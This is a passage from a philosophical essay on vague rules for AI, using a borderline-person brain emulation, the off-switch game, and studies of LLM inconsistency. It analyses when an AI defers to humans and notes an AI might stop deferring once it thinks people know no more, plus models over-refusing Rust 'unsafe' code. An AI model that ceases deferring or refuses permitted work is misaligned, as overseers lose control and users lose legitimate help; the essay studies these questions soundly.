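The engineer can avoid the dispute about truth by using "determinately", which supervaluationists define as truth on every admissible precisification. She could write either of these rules:

- **Strict:** delete only what is determinately not a person.
- **Permissive:** never delete what is determinately a person.

The emulation is neither determinately a person nor determinately not one, so the strict rule makes the AI keep it, while the permissive rule lets the AI delete it and save 10 units. Epistemicists can also use these rules if they take "determinately a person" to mean that people could know it is a person.

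Both rules do more than clarify "do not destroy a person". On the capacity precisification, the original rule forbids deleting the file, but the permissive one allows it. On the other three, the strict rule forbids a deletion that the original allows. The meaning of "person" doesn't favour either change, so the engineer needs a moral reason for the one she makes.

One possible reason for the strict rule comes from what Williams calls moral safety, the idea that if it would be wrong to bring something about, it is also wrong to risk it. We could extend this from risk to indeterminacy, so that an act is wrong unless it determinately avoids the bad result. But anyone who accepts the extended principle in general would have to apply it to abortion when the embryo is a borderline case of a person. (Sorensen has discussed vagueness in connection with abortion.) Someone might reasonably accept the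 principle when caution means giving up 10 units of storage and reject it when caution would demand far more of a pregnant woman.

The strict rule also requires the AI to keep the file however much deleting it would save. An AI that followed the worst-case rule would delete the file if doing so saved 150 units, because the worst possible result would then be a gain of 50.

Williams uses the bower bird again to show a problem with the permissive rule. You have promised to bring the bird something blue, and you have a blue plastic spoon and a fork that is somewhere between green and blue. You should take the spoon. But the rule permits any act unless it is true that the act is wrong, so you may take either. Similarly, an AI following the permissive rule could delete the emulation to free up space, even when deleting an old log file of the same size would work just as well.

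The strict rule has the opposite problem. If you must choose between the borderline fork and a red knife, you should take the fork, even though it might not keep your promise. Suppose a power cut forces the AI to shut down either a patient's ventilator or the failing disk that holds the emulation. If the strict rule covers everything the AI might destroy, it forbids both shutdowns and gives the AI no reason to save the patient over the emulation, even though the patient is determinately a person.

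A better rule would rank the options. The AI would delete clear non-persons first, borderline cases only if that was not enough, and a clear person only as a last resort. Williams's theory supports this ranking. He thinks that taking either the spoon or the fork is permissible, but that someone who takes the fork can keep the promise only by an unreliable method, and that a moral person prefers a reliable one.

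Williams also considers choosing whichever act is permissible to the highest degree. This works for the cutlery but is less convincing for the emulation. If "permissible" means "best", deletion is permissible on three of the four precisifications, so under this rule the AI should delete the file. But when we applied the degrees to the 100 units instead, deletion was worth −15. Williams notes that the similar method for ordinary uncertainty, choosing the act most likely to be permissible, is known to fail, since Jill could never prescribe drug A under it.

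### Borderline cases of "determinately"

Suppose there is a series of emulations, each missing slightly more of the brain than the one before. Under the original rule, it is unclear where in the series the AI is allowed to start deleting. Under the strict rule, the AI is allowed to start where the emulations become determinately not persons, but because of higher-order vagueness, that point is unclear too. Writing "determinately" twice would protect a few more emulations, but the boundary would be just as unclear.

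I think the change still helps, because the new doubtful cases are files that barely count as borderline persons, if at all. A wrong guess about one of them is much less serious than a wrong guess about a file in the middle of the series.

The strict rule also has a loophole. An operator could erase an emulation's memories a few at a time until it was determinately not a person, then tell the AI to delete what was left. "Do not destroy a person" might already forbid this, since erasing the memories could itself destroy a person, but a rule against deletion would have to cover damage as well.

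Some indeterminacy doesn't come from any word in the rule, so rewording the rule can't remove it. The choice between the two charities depends on how much weight to give art against suffering, which is unsettled, and there is no vague noun to put "determinately" in front of. The same difficulty would arise if the storage system had to weigh the emulation against a hospital's research data.

### Not creating the borderline case

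Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, recommend that developers avoid the problem by not creating an AI if it is unclear whether it would deserve the kind of moral consideration a human being does. They call this the Design Policy of the Excluded Middle. The "middle" is the range of systems whose moral status is unclear, and the policy is unrelated to the logical law of excluded middle.

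Their reason is that either way of treating such a system could be terrible. If we give it full consideration, we might let five people die in a fire to save six robots that turn out to have no experiences. If we don't, we might be enslaving or killing beings who matter as much as we do. No wording of a rule removes this dilemma. A strict rule that protects anything that may be a person is cautious when applied to files in a data centre, but following it in the fire could mean letting five people die for robots that experience nothing.

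Schwitzgebel and Garza think caution makes particular sense here because creating such an AI is optional, and nothing too horrible is likely to happen if we refrain. They offer the policy as a guideline with exceptions and admit it could be "quite restrictive". They are unsure whether a similar policy should apply to AI with the moral status of an animal, since the moral claims of animals are already so unclear.

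In *AI Systems Must Not Confuse Users about Their Sentience or Moral Status* (2023), Schwitzgebel argues that an AI's design and interface should make the right way to treat it obvious. He later worded the policy to cover any AI whose moral standing is unclear. Under this policy, developers should make only systems that are clearly not conscious or systems that clearly deserve consideration as sentient beings. In *AI and Consciousness*, he has since allowed that creating AI with debatably animal-like consciousness might be permissible if we commit to treating it appropriately.

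Schwitzgebel's second option may be hard to carry out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that anyone trying to build a clearly sentient AI would probably have to pass through a "muddled middle ground" first. The problem is worse for emulations. A complete, running emulation with a normal memory would count as a person on three of the four precisifications, but not on the biological one. As long as the biological precisification is admissible, no emulation is determinately a person, however good it is.

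Schwitzgebel and Garza hope that research on consciousness and ethics will shrink the middle. This should work where we are merely ignorant, but Schwitzgebel has since argued that some of the middle may be indeterminate. *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness* (2026) considers global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many separate processes. On the standard version, this happens completely or not at all, so borderline cases are rare in people. An AI might instead make information available to only some of its processes, and there might then be no fact about whether it was conscious. Research could show that such a system was a borderline case but couldn't move it out of the middle. If the theory is right, developers could do more to avoid such cases by choosing designs that share information completely or not at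 all.

McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, objects that the policy still needs a line between AI that is certainly not conscious and AI that might be. People disagree about where that line falls, since some confidently rule out consciousness in today's language models and others do not. The problem closely resembles higher-order vagueness, except that McClelland is concerned with uncertainty about which cases are uncertain.

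McClelland suggests a different test, whether an AI has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. He compares this to asking whether sharks experience colour. Sharks lack the cells needed to distinguish colours, so we can answer no without deciding whether they are conscious. Similarly, an AI without such states could not suffer even if it were conscious. Under his proposal, developers could build AIs of that kind without worry and would avoid building the rest. If advanced AI turned out to need such states, we would lose its benefits, but he thinks it is up to critics to show that it does.

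McClelland's test would probably have prevented the paused emulation, since a working copy of a human brain would presumably have states like pain and pleasure. But he assumes that only beings with good or bad experiences matter morally. Someone who cares about memory and conversation for their own sake could still face borderline persons among the systems his test allows. Research may reduce our uncertainty about which states an AI has, as he expects, but it won't remove any borderline cases of "would feel good or bad" itself.

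Developers could also apply the policy by degrees. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) raises the possibility of taxing the creation or use of AI in proportion to how uncertain its moral status is. This would avoid a sharp line between permitted and forbidden systems, but someone would have to quantify the uncertainty, and counting precisifications is a poor way to do that.

### When the file already exists

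A policy about what to create doesn't cover what the storage system should do with a file already on its disk. Deleting the emulation because nobody should have made it would be a mistake, since the policy is meant to avoid the risk of destroying someone and deletion would take that risk. The operators could still follow the policy by not making more emulations like it.

Repairing the file wouldn't avoid the borderline case either. If they restored the missing parts and ran it, it would count as a person on three precisifications instead of one, but it would still be borderline.

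Wolfson (2026), in *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research*, doubts that avoidance will make such questions rare, because consciousness might emerge unintentionally as AI becomes more capable, and competing companies are unlikely to hold back. Wolfson therefore proposes three levels of protection. Systems with no sign of inner experience get the protection we give equipment. Those that show distress, express preferences or refer to themselves get partial moral consideration, and those we can confirm or strongly presume to be conscious get full moral consideration.

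These levels depend on observable behaviour, and a paused file has none. The AI would treat it as equipment until someone ran it, and then the emulation might remember its past and ask what was happening. That seems wrong when the AI already knows what the emulation would do if run. The levels would fit emulations better if they also counted behaviour that we can reliably predict.

Partial protection can mean different kinds of protection or the same protections with less weight, a distinction made in *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026). If the kinds differ, the operators might have a duty not to delete the emulation but no duty to run it. If the weight is lower, destroying the emulation might count as a loss of 25 units instead of 100, so the AI could delete it to prevent a loss of 26.

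Reduced weight has the advantage that losing one more synapse would never make a difference of 100 units. But it fits best if moral status comes in degrees. In the emulation example, the loss is either 100 or 0, so a loss of 25 is not correct on any precisification. The figure of 25 is a compromise, like the cheap treatment for the borderline patient, and people who reject that compromise should reject this one too.

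### Avoiding borderline harm

Borderline cases of harm are much harder to avoid. People can avoid wronging an emulation by not building one, but almost anything an AI does for people might be a borderline harm to someone, and so might doing nothing. Suppose a medical assistant has a frightening test result to pass on. It may be unclear whether the distress of hearing it now would count as harm, and just as unclear whether a night's delay would.

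A strict rule, "do only what is determinately not harmful", could therefore leave the assistant with no permissible option. A permissive rule, "never do what is determinately harmful", would allow borderline harms that can add up to a clear one. Suppose that taking 700 millilitres of blood from a patient is a borderline harm and taking 1,400 is clearly harmful. An AI that checked each request separately could approve two draws of 700 on the same afternoon, so the rule would have to apply to the total.

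On the other hand, "harm" is often easier to replace than "person". A hospital can limit how much blood its system may take in a day without deciding exactly where harm begins, and it can give more weight to severe pain than to mild pain. Developers who measured harms this way would still have to decide how much pain a faster diagnosis justifies, and that question can stay unsettled however carefully they write the rule.

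## When should an AI ask, and can it tell which cases call for asking?

No matter how carefully developers write a rule, an AI will sometimes meet a case the rule leaves open. It could stop and ask somebody, but questions take up people's time, so it needs a reason to ask. It also can't ask about a case unless it notices that the case is unclear.

### What an answer is worth

The usual reason for asking comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which models a robot that a person can switch off. The robot aims to do what is best for her but is unsure of the value, U, that she would place on a certain act. It can act at once, which gives her U, or switch itself off, which gives her 0. It can also tell her its plan and wait for her to allow the act or switch the robot off.

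If she knows U and chooses well, she will allow the act only when U is positive. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the expected value on the robot's credences. A robot that doesn't wait can do no better than max(E[U], 0). The gain from waiting is the difference:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

For the storage system, the act is deleting the paused emulation, and keeping the file corresponds to switching off. The AI has a credence of 0.25 that the file is a person, so U has a 0.25 chance of being −90 and a 0.75 chance of being 10. Without an answer, the AI would keep the file, which is worth 0, because deleting it has an expected value of −15. Waiting for an answer is worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 = 7.5, so the gain from waiting is 7.5 − 0 = 7.5.

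If the AI's credence is p instead of 0.25, the gain from asking is 90p when p is below 0.1 and 10(1 − p) when it is higher. The gain peaks at 9 when p = 0.1, where keeping and deleting have equal expected value. If answering a question took engineer time worth 1 unit, the AI should ask whenever p was between about 0.011 and 0.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern in their game, where the robot has more reason to wait when it is more uncertain about U and less when the expected value of the act is far from 0.

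All this assumes that the person chooses well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. Suppose the engineer gives the right answer about the emulation with probability r. Waiting is then worth 7.5r − 22.5(1 − r), or 30r − 22.5. That comes to 4.5 if she is right nine times out of ten, but if she is right less than three-quarters of the time, the AI would do better to keep the file without asking her.

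The robot's uncertainty also matters in later work on the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes how a robot that is too certain has less reason to defer to someone it knows to be irrational, while one that is too uncertain waits so often that it is little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people reason imperfectly, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is unsure what they want.

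### When nobody knows more than the machine

The engineer may have nothing to tell the AI about the boundary. The AI already knows every physical and functional fact about the file, and if Williamson is right, no human can know where the boundary of "person" lies. If she also has a credence of 0.25 that the file is a person, she will do the same calculation and tell the AI to keep the file. The AI ends up with 0, as it would have without asking, so the gain from asking is zero.

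On Williamson's view, the engineer can't know where the boundary is, but her guesses could still be better than the AI's. They would be worth following only if they were right more than three-quarters of the time, and no one can independently check how often anyone guesses an unknowable boundary correctly. If Kerr and Scharp are right that data on usage could reveal the boundary, an AI with access to the data would probably know more than the engineer, so she should ask the AI.

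On the supervaluationist view, neither the AI nor the engineer has anything to find out. The AI knows what deletion is worth on each precisification, so it lacks the kind of uncertainty the off-switch game requires. The table shows what happens if the AI thinks the engineer is equally likely to say "keep" and "delete".

| | Capacity precisification | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | −90 | 10 |
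| Keep without asking | 0 | 0 |
| Ask and do what she says | −45 | 5 |

Asking is not the best option on any precisification, so Caprice forbids it even when it takes no time or effort. It is no better than the coin that the broker offered Alpha. If the AI already knew what the engineer would say, asking would be as good as acting on that answer directly, but any time or effort it took would make it worse.

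The engineer may still know something else that helps, such as what the rule is for. Susan could have phoned her father and learned what worried him about strangers, though he couldn't have told her whether the old lady was one. Dorr imagines a language in which someone who finds a fruit tree must either hoot or yelp, and in some cases both signals are about equally likely to mislead the listener. The speaker knows all about the tree, but she could choose more easily if she knew how the listener would take each signal. Similarly, an AI that knows everything about the file may not know what the engineer expects of a system with a rule about "persons".

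That kind of information can also be unavailable. The engineer may never have thought about incomplete emulations, and she may be as torn as anyone else when the AI describes one.

### Asking for a decision

Suppose a homeowner asks a decorator to paint her hall dark green, and the only paint available is borderline dark. She knows less about paint than he does and can't tell him whether the colour is really dark. He should still show her a sample before he starts, because it is her hall and she has the authority to decide.

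The AI could have the same reason to ask the engineer, even if she has no information to give it. A decision about the emulation would be hers or her employer's, not the AI's. This reason for asking affects how the AI should behave even before we know what such a decision settles or who may make it.

If an AI only wants information, a good prediction of the answer is nearly as useful as the answer. A system that is 95% sure an engineer would say "delete" would learn little from asking her. But if it needs her decision, a prediction isn't enough, just as a bank that expects a customer to sign for a withdrawal still can't pay out the money until she does. The same distinction applies to second opinions. It is sensible to ask two doctors about a rash, but an AI that asks a second manager after the first has refused is looking for someone who will say yes.

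The calculation of 7.5 units doesn't apply to authority either. It limits how much the AI should give up for information, but the decorator should show his client the sample even if he is certain which answer would please her most. He doesn't ask her about every brushstroke. People who give instructions usually leave small choices to whoever carries them out, and an AI would need some idea of which choices its operators wanted to keep for themselves.

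Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a cooperative robot has an incentive to defer to a person because it is uncertain about her preferences and assumes she is good at acting on them. An AI with no other reason to defer could stop asking about borderline cases once it realised that people knew no more than it did. Designers who want it to keep asking would have to make it respect people's authority as well as their knowledge.

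### How people treat borderline cases

An AI that should ask about borderline cases must be able to recognise them. One way to look for signs that a case is borderline is to study what people say about such cases.

Bonini, Osherson and colleagues (1999), in *On the Psychology of Vague Predicates*, gave questionnaires to students at Italian universities. One group wrote down the smallest height that makes it true to say that a man is tall, and another group the greatest height that makes it false. They answered similar questions about other words. In a later study, students did the same for averages, which have exact values that few people know. Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach (2011), in *Vagueness, logic and use*, reproduce these results:

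| | Mean lowest value at which the description applies | Mean highest value at which it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Tall man | 179.6 cm | 164.1 cm |
| Old person | 76.6 years | 62.3 years |
| Long film | 165.2 minutes | 122.0 minutes |
| At least average height for a 30-year-old Italian man | 171.5 cm | 150.5 cm |
| At least average age for an adult Italian | 55.7 years | 35.8 years |
| At least average length for a film at a Venice festival | 131.1 minutes | 83.7 minutes |

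Every row shows a gap. On average, the height at which the students began to call a man tall was about 15 centimetres above the height at which they stopped denying that he was. This counts against subvaluationism, which predicts an overlap because it holds that a borderline man is both tall and not tall. Supervaluationists would expect a gap, but the averages, which have sharp boundaries, produced gaps too. Bonini and colleagues, who included Williamson, concluded that people treat "tall" as a word with a sharp boundary in an unknown place. When people are unsure, they would rather leave the word out than use it wrongly.

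Serchuk and colleagues found two faults in the questions. First, asking for "the smallest height" assumes that there is one, which the study was partly meant to test. Even an epistemicist, who thinks there is one but that nobody knows it, should leave the answer blank. Second, the form asked students to complete the sentence "a man is tall if his height is greater than or equal to ...". Somebody who thinks tallness begins at 170 centimetres can truthfully write 180, which would widen the gap. Serchuk and colleagues ran the original questions and a clearer version with 713 students in Calgary and Toronto. The clearer version gave very different results, which did not support the original conclusion.

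Even without these faults, similar gaps would be weak evidence of a similar cause. A student who is unsure of the average height could look it up, but there is nowhere to look up the minimum height of a tall man.

### "Tall and not tall"

Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, tested people's judgments more directly. They showed 76 students in Canada a picture of five men in a police line-up, with heights from 5 feet 4 inches to 6 feet 6 inches. For each man, the students marked four statements "true", "false" or "can't tell". Nearly everyone agreed that the tallest man was tall and that the shortest wasn't. The man of 5 feet 11 inches divided them:

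| Statement | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

In classical logic, anyone who thinks "he is not tall" is false should think "he is tall" is true. But 67.1% of the students rejected the first statement and only 46.1% accepted the second. Alxatib and Pelletier take this to support theories with gaps between truth and falsity. An epistemicist could say that the students were being cautious, but then they should have chosen "can't tell", and few did. Caution also doesn't seem to explain why anyone would call "he is tall and not tall" true.

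The last two rows are also a problem for supervaluationists, because both statements are false on every precisification. Supervaluationists may accept "neither tall nor not tall" as a way of saying that there is a gap, but they should still reject "tall and not tall". Only 13 of the 76 students answered this way. More than half of those who accepted "neither" also accepted "tall and not tall".

To explain the pattern, Alxatib and Pelletier suggest that "tall" has two readings. On the strong reading, a man is tall if he is tall on every precisification, and on the weak one, if he is tall on at least one. Listeners prefer the strong reading because it is more informative, so many reject both "he is tall" and "he is not tall". But "he is tall and not tall" would be true of nobody on the strong reading, so listeners use the weak one, on which it means that he is borderline.

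If this is right, the students were not really accepting a contradiction, and their answers don't refute either theory. Supervaluationists and epistemicists can both adopt the explanation, since an epistemicist can replace "tall on every precisification" with "known to be tall". Data like these can count against a claim about how people use a word, such as the claim that they will say "can't tell" in borderline cases, but can't show whether the word has a boundary that nobody knows.

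They are more useful for detecting borderline cases. Very few students said "can't tell" about the borderline man, so an AI that waited for people to express doubt would miss most of the evidence. A near-even split over "he is tall" is a better sign, though people also split over questions that neither side finds borderline. Agreement with "he is tall and not tall" might help to distinguish the two kinds of split. Someone who thinks it is clearly wrong to kill one person to save five would probably not accept that it is "wrong and not wrong". The test may work less well for "person", because people could agree that the emulation "is and isn't a person" and mean only that it resembles people in some ways.

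People's answers also depend on what else they have seen. In the experiments in *Manifestation of Vagueness in Language Use*, participants sorting a gradual series stopped applying a word at different points near the borderline area. How they sorted a borderline item depended on whether it looked more like the clear positive cases in the series or the clear negative ones. An engineer who had just reviewed ten complete, running emulations might therefore answer differently from one who had just reviewed ten old log files.

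### Using disagreement between models

Developers can't run a survey every time a system meets a hard case, but they could give the case to several language models and treat disagreement as a sign that the rule is unclear. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generating more than 300,000 requests that each set two values against each other, such as doing what a user asks and giving a company sound advice. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. For each request, Claude 4 Opus, one of the twelve, wrote a scale from 0 to 6 for scoring how far an answer favoured each value, and the researchers used the spread of the scores to measure disagreement. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

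Zhang and colleagues then compared the answers of five OpenAI models with OpenAI's published specification, which describes how its models should behave. Three models acting as judges found, by majority vote, problems with all five answers in 0.7% of the cases where the five models largely agreed and in 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. This is surprising because five very different answers should be more likely to include an acceptable one. When none is acceptable, the fault may lie in the specification.

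Some of the faults were contradictions, as when the specification requires a model both to assume the user has good intentions and to withhold dangerous information. Such conflicts could arise even if every word were precise. Other faults resemble borderline cases. In one example, a parent asks for a home-schooling science curriculum that leaves out evolution and climate change, and a model supplies it. Judges who read the same text disagreed about what counts as accurate. One passed the answer because it contained nothing false, while another failed it because leaving out two well-established theories was not factually accurate.

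Such differences were common. Each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers, and overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

But models also disagree because some make mistakes. When a user asked for code with "unsafe" types in the programming language Rust, some models refused, although "unsafe" is an ordinary technical term there. An AI that sent every disagreement to a person would send this one too, even though the solution is a better model rather than a human decision.

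Some unclear rules also produce no disagreement among models. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues argue that this conflicts with the specification's principle that no topic is off limits, even though the same document supports the models' concern for accuracy. A system that relied on disagreement would have missed this conflict. The same could happen with the paused emulation if every model had learned to treat stored files as property.

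### One question in nine wordings

A single model can also give conflicting answers, which matters in practice now that American judges have begun consulting ChatGPT. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) reports that one judge asked it for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", and another, in an animal-cruelty case, used it to test whether shutting a dog in a car for more than an hour in 98-degree heat is harmful. The paper points out that asking for the ordinary meaning assumes that there is one correct answer and that the model can supply it. Most critics have attacked only the second assumption, but a supervaluationist would reject the first for borderline cases.

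*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested the second. In its example, based on the landscaping lawsuit, a child is hurt on an in-ground trampoline that a contractor installed, and the question is whether his insurance for "landscaping" covers him. The test itself used 138 short cases adapted from an earlier study of how people interpret insurance contracts. Each of 15 models answered every case under nine wordings of the question, such as "is he covered?", "is he not covered?" and "do you disagree that he is covered?". A model's answers to a case counted as consistent if they all amounted to the same verdict.

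Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a case produced the same verdict in all nine wordings. Some of the wordings confuse people too, but even without the four that caused the most trouble, verdicts were unanimous in only a third of the cases. One large model's rate of "covered" verdicts changed by 46 percentage points when it was asked whether it agreed that the policyholder was not covered, rather than whether it agreed that the policyholder was covered.

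It is hard to believe that nearly all of these cases are borderline. In one, a driver's insurance policy covers accessories in his car, and an accident damages his satellite navigation system. A model whose answer varies in this case is unreliable, so if its answer also varied in the trampoline case, we would learn nothing about the word "landscaping".

Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models' answers with those of about 30 people per case. GPT-4 matched people best. With the most favourable cut-off, its probabilities predicted the majority's verdict 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing "covered". In another case, a sculptor fills her bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water. GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17% of people agreed, so the model's confidence was as misleading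 here as its wavering was in other cases.

Most of the models in this study had little training beyond predicting text, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. Newer models may answer much more consistently, but a consistent model can still miss differences in meaning. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that people thought it wrong to set traps for stray cats but acceptable to set them for rats, whereas the models rated both as wrong. In general, small wording changes that altered the meaning changed people's ratings much more than the models'.

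### An unclear word or an unreliable model?

Results like these are hard to interpret without comparable data from people. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026), Claude Haiku turned vague words of degree into numerical changes to a system's settings. It distinguished strong words from weak ones but lost many of the finer distinctions, and the current settings affected its choice more than the word did. Losing those distinctions may be a weakness of the model, or English speakers may not agree on any difference between "slightly" and "somewhat" either. The study has not yet compared the model with people. *VAQUUM* (2025) compares models with people on words like "few" and "many" in descriptions of images. It finds that models follow human judgments to some extent, but that the result depends on how the models are tested.

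A model's words can also be unclear because they leave a comparison unstated, even when the case isn't borderline. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) uses the example of a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall. Whether he counts as tall depends on whether the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds or with people in general. The paper argues that a model has no intentions to settle this, so unless it takes the comparison from the user's request, what its sentence means is indeterminate. Many people would dispute this view of models, but people's instructions can leave the comparison unstated too. If a nurse tells an AI to report "high" temperatures, it may need to ask whether she means high for a newborn or for an adult. She can tell it which, just as a speaker can clarify an ambiguous word.

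Developers could separate the word's contribution from the model's by stating a precise definition. For the emulation, they could proceed as follows:

1. Ask the model about clear cases, such as a grown woman and an empty disk.
2. Ask whether the paused emulation is a person, in many wordings with the same meaning.
3. Repeat the question with each of the four precisifications written into it.

A reliable model should give steady answers in the first step. In the third step, it should say that the file is a person on the capacity precisification but not on the others, however the question is worded. If it does both and wavers only in the second step, the word's vagueness is probably the reason. If it also wavers in the third step, it can't apply even an exact definition, so its wavering is not evidence of a borderline case.

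This procedure would still miss a borderline case if the model had learned to give the same answer every time. A more direct method is to look for admissible precisifications that disagree about the case, as the four for "person" do. The model could misjudge which ones are admissible, but the method doesn't depend on its answers varying, and epistemicists can use it too.

It would also give the AI a better question to ask. If the AI asked the engineer only "Is this file a person?", she might look for a fact that neither of them can find. The AI could instead tell her that the file counts as a person if it only has to be able to remember and converse when run, but not if an emulation must also be complete or running. It could then ask her which of these the rule should mean.

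## What does a human decision about the boundary settle, and who may make it?

Suppose the engineer tells the storage system that an emulation must be running to count as a person. The AI's rule then allows it to delete the paused file. The engineer may have stated what "person" already meant, picked one of several meanings the word allowed, or given it a new meaning. Whether she could have been mistaken, and what authority she needed, depend on which of these she did.

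### Reporting, choosing and changing

Someone who reports a boundary states where it already is, and their authority doesn't make the report correct. If the smallest heap has 4,200 grains, a judge who finds that it has 4,100 is wrong, even if nobody can appeal her decision.

Someone who chooses a boundary picks one of the several ways of making the word precise that its meaning allows (its "admissible precisifications"). A person who counted 14 among Fine's "nice" numbers would be making such a choice, which might be inconvenient but couldn't be inaccurate.

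A decision changes a word's meaning when it goes outside the word's admissible precisifications. All four precisifications of "person" include every living human being, so an engineer who decided that patients under anaesthetic were not persons would be changing the word's meaning. Because "admissible" is itself vague, some decisions will be borderline cases between choosing a precisification and changing the meaning.

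| | Reporting the boundary | Choosing a boundary | Changing the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | Possible, but nobody can know that the report is correct | Impossible, because the word already has exactly one boundary | Possible |
| Supervaluationism | Impossible in a borderline case, except to report that it is borderline | Possible | Possible |

If epistemicism is true, the engineer's answer either matches the existing boundary by luck or, once people adopt it, moves the boundary. She can't tell which, but she doesn't need to if she words her answer as an instruction, such as "From today, 'person' in this rule covers emulations only while they are running." That instruction makes the rule more precise whether epistemicism or supervaluationism is true. The two theories disagree only about whether there was already a correct answer before she gave it.

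### What a new definition leaves alone

In *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, Silk (2019) gives an example of how little a definition can do. If everyone called tails "legs", the sentence "horses have one leg" would be true, but horses would have as many legs as they do now. Silk contrasts this with promising, where saying "I promise" gives you a new obligation.

Redefining "person" doesn't change the things the word is applied to. Suppose the data centre deletes 40 paused emulations in March, and in April its operators decide that no emulation is a person. Under the new definition, they can truthfully write in their annual report that the centre destroyed no persons that year. But their decision gives anyone who was worried about the 40 files in March no reason to stop worrying.

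If there is a moral fact about whether anyone may destroy the file, the engineer's decision before a deletion doesn't change it, just as it didn't differ between Ashby and Barton. An AI with a credence of 0.25 that destroying the file is wrong should still value deletion at −15, unless it treats her answer as evidence. It might do that if she had thought hard about what people owe to emulations, but then it would be relying on her moral judgment, not her authority over the rule.

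So the engineer's decision settles what the rule permits. This is useful because 1,000 instances can then treat identical files alike, and everyone knows who made the choice. To settle what is morally permissible, people would need to do something more like making a promise.

### The skateboard in the park

Courts have long decided borderline cases under rules that other people wrote. In a standard example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, an ordinance bans vehicles from a park. Suppose a skateboard is a borderline vehicle, and a judge has to decide whether the ban covers it.

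Soames used this example to argue that epistemicists can't explain why vague laws are useful. If the council passed the ban to reduce pollution, the judge should let skateboards in, since they don't pollute. But if the council wanted to prevent accidents on crowded paths, she should keep them out. By using a vague word, the council leaves hard cases to someone who will know more about them when they arise. On Soames's own theory, "vehicle" is undefined for skateboards, so the judge can decide either way without contradicting the law.

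According to Soames, an epistemicist judge has less freedom. She believes that the ban already either covers skateboards or doesn't, and her first duty is to apply the law as it most probably stands. Skateboards resemble cars more than they resemble clear non-vehicles, such as the number 7, so they are probably vehicles. She would then have to apply the ban to them whatever the council's purpose was.

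Silk replies that the purpose may be evidence of where the boundary lies. If a word's extension depends on how people use it, their aims in using it could matter too. If a council wrote "vehicle" with crowding in mind, that aim may have helped put skateboards inside the word's extension. The epistemicist judge can therefore reach different verdicts in the two parks while still trying to report what the law already was.

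This works only if the council's purpose carries enough weight, but one ordinance is a tiny part of a whole community's use of a word. Silk's reply is more plausible if the extension of "vehicle" can vary from one text to another, as the extension of "tall" varies with the comparison.

Silk's second reply doesn't depend on this. Epistemicism is a theory about words, and it leaves open what judges may do. An epistemicist can accept a legal principle that a judge does nothing wrong by deciding a borderline case either way. There would then be a hidden fact about whether a skateboard was a vehicle in the council's language, but no single right answer to how the judge should decide. Once she had decided, the courts would be speaking a slightly different language, in which "skateboards are vehicles" was true or false depending on her ruling. Silk adds that this applies only to genuine borderline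 cases, and that some legal systems may also require the decision to set a precedent.

Conversely, someone who thinks vague words have no hidden boundaries can still hold that judges must treat every statute as if it had one and must not rely on their own moral views. Whether judges have discretion therefore depends on the rules of the legal system, not on which theory of vagueness is right.

Silk says much the same about the worry that borderline cases make the law arbitrary. A skateboarder who is fined will see that the judge could have ruled the other way, and it won't comfort him to learn that the law had an answer all along but nobody could have known it.

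If Silk is right, designers can let an engineer decide about the emulation without first choosing between Williamson and Fine. But they still have to write rules about discretion that specify who decides, whether that person may use her own moral judgment, and whether her decision binds the system in later cases.

### States that have legislated on "person"

Some American states have already decided, at least for legal purposes, whether AI counts as a "person". Idaho was the first. Under the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2022), "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". The governor signed the law in March 2022, according to LegiScan's *ID H0720* (2022), and it took effect that July. The law does not affect the legal personhood that Idaho already recognised for corporations and towns.

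Utah followed in May 2024. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) provides that "a governmental entity may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" any of eleven kinds of thing, including AI, bodies of water, weather and plants. The Utah Code (2024) separately defines legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual or another legal person.

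A Tennessee bill originally defined "natural person" as a living member of the species *Homo sapiens*. LegiList's *SB 837* (2025) records that senators dropped this definition in April 2026 and kept one provision, which excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. FastDemocracy (2025) lists the bill as law from April 28, 2026.

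The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would go further and declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state". They could not marry, own property or serve as company directors. As of April 2026, the bill was still in committee, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*.

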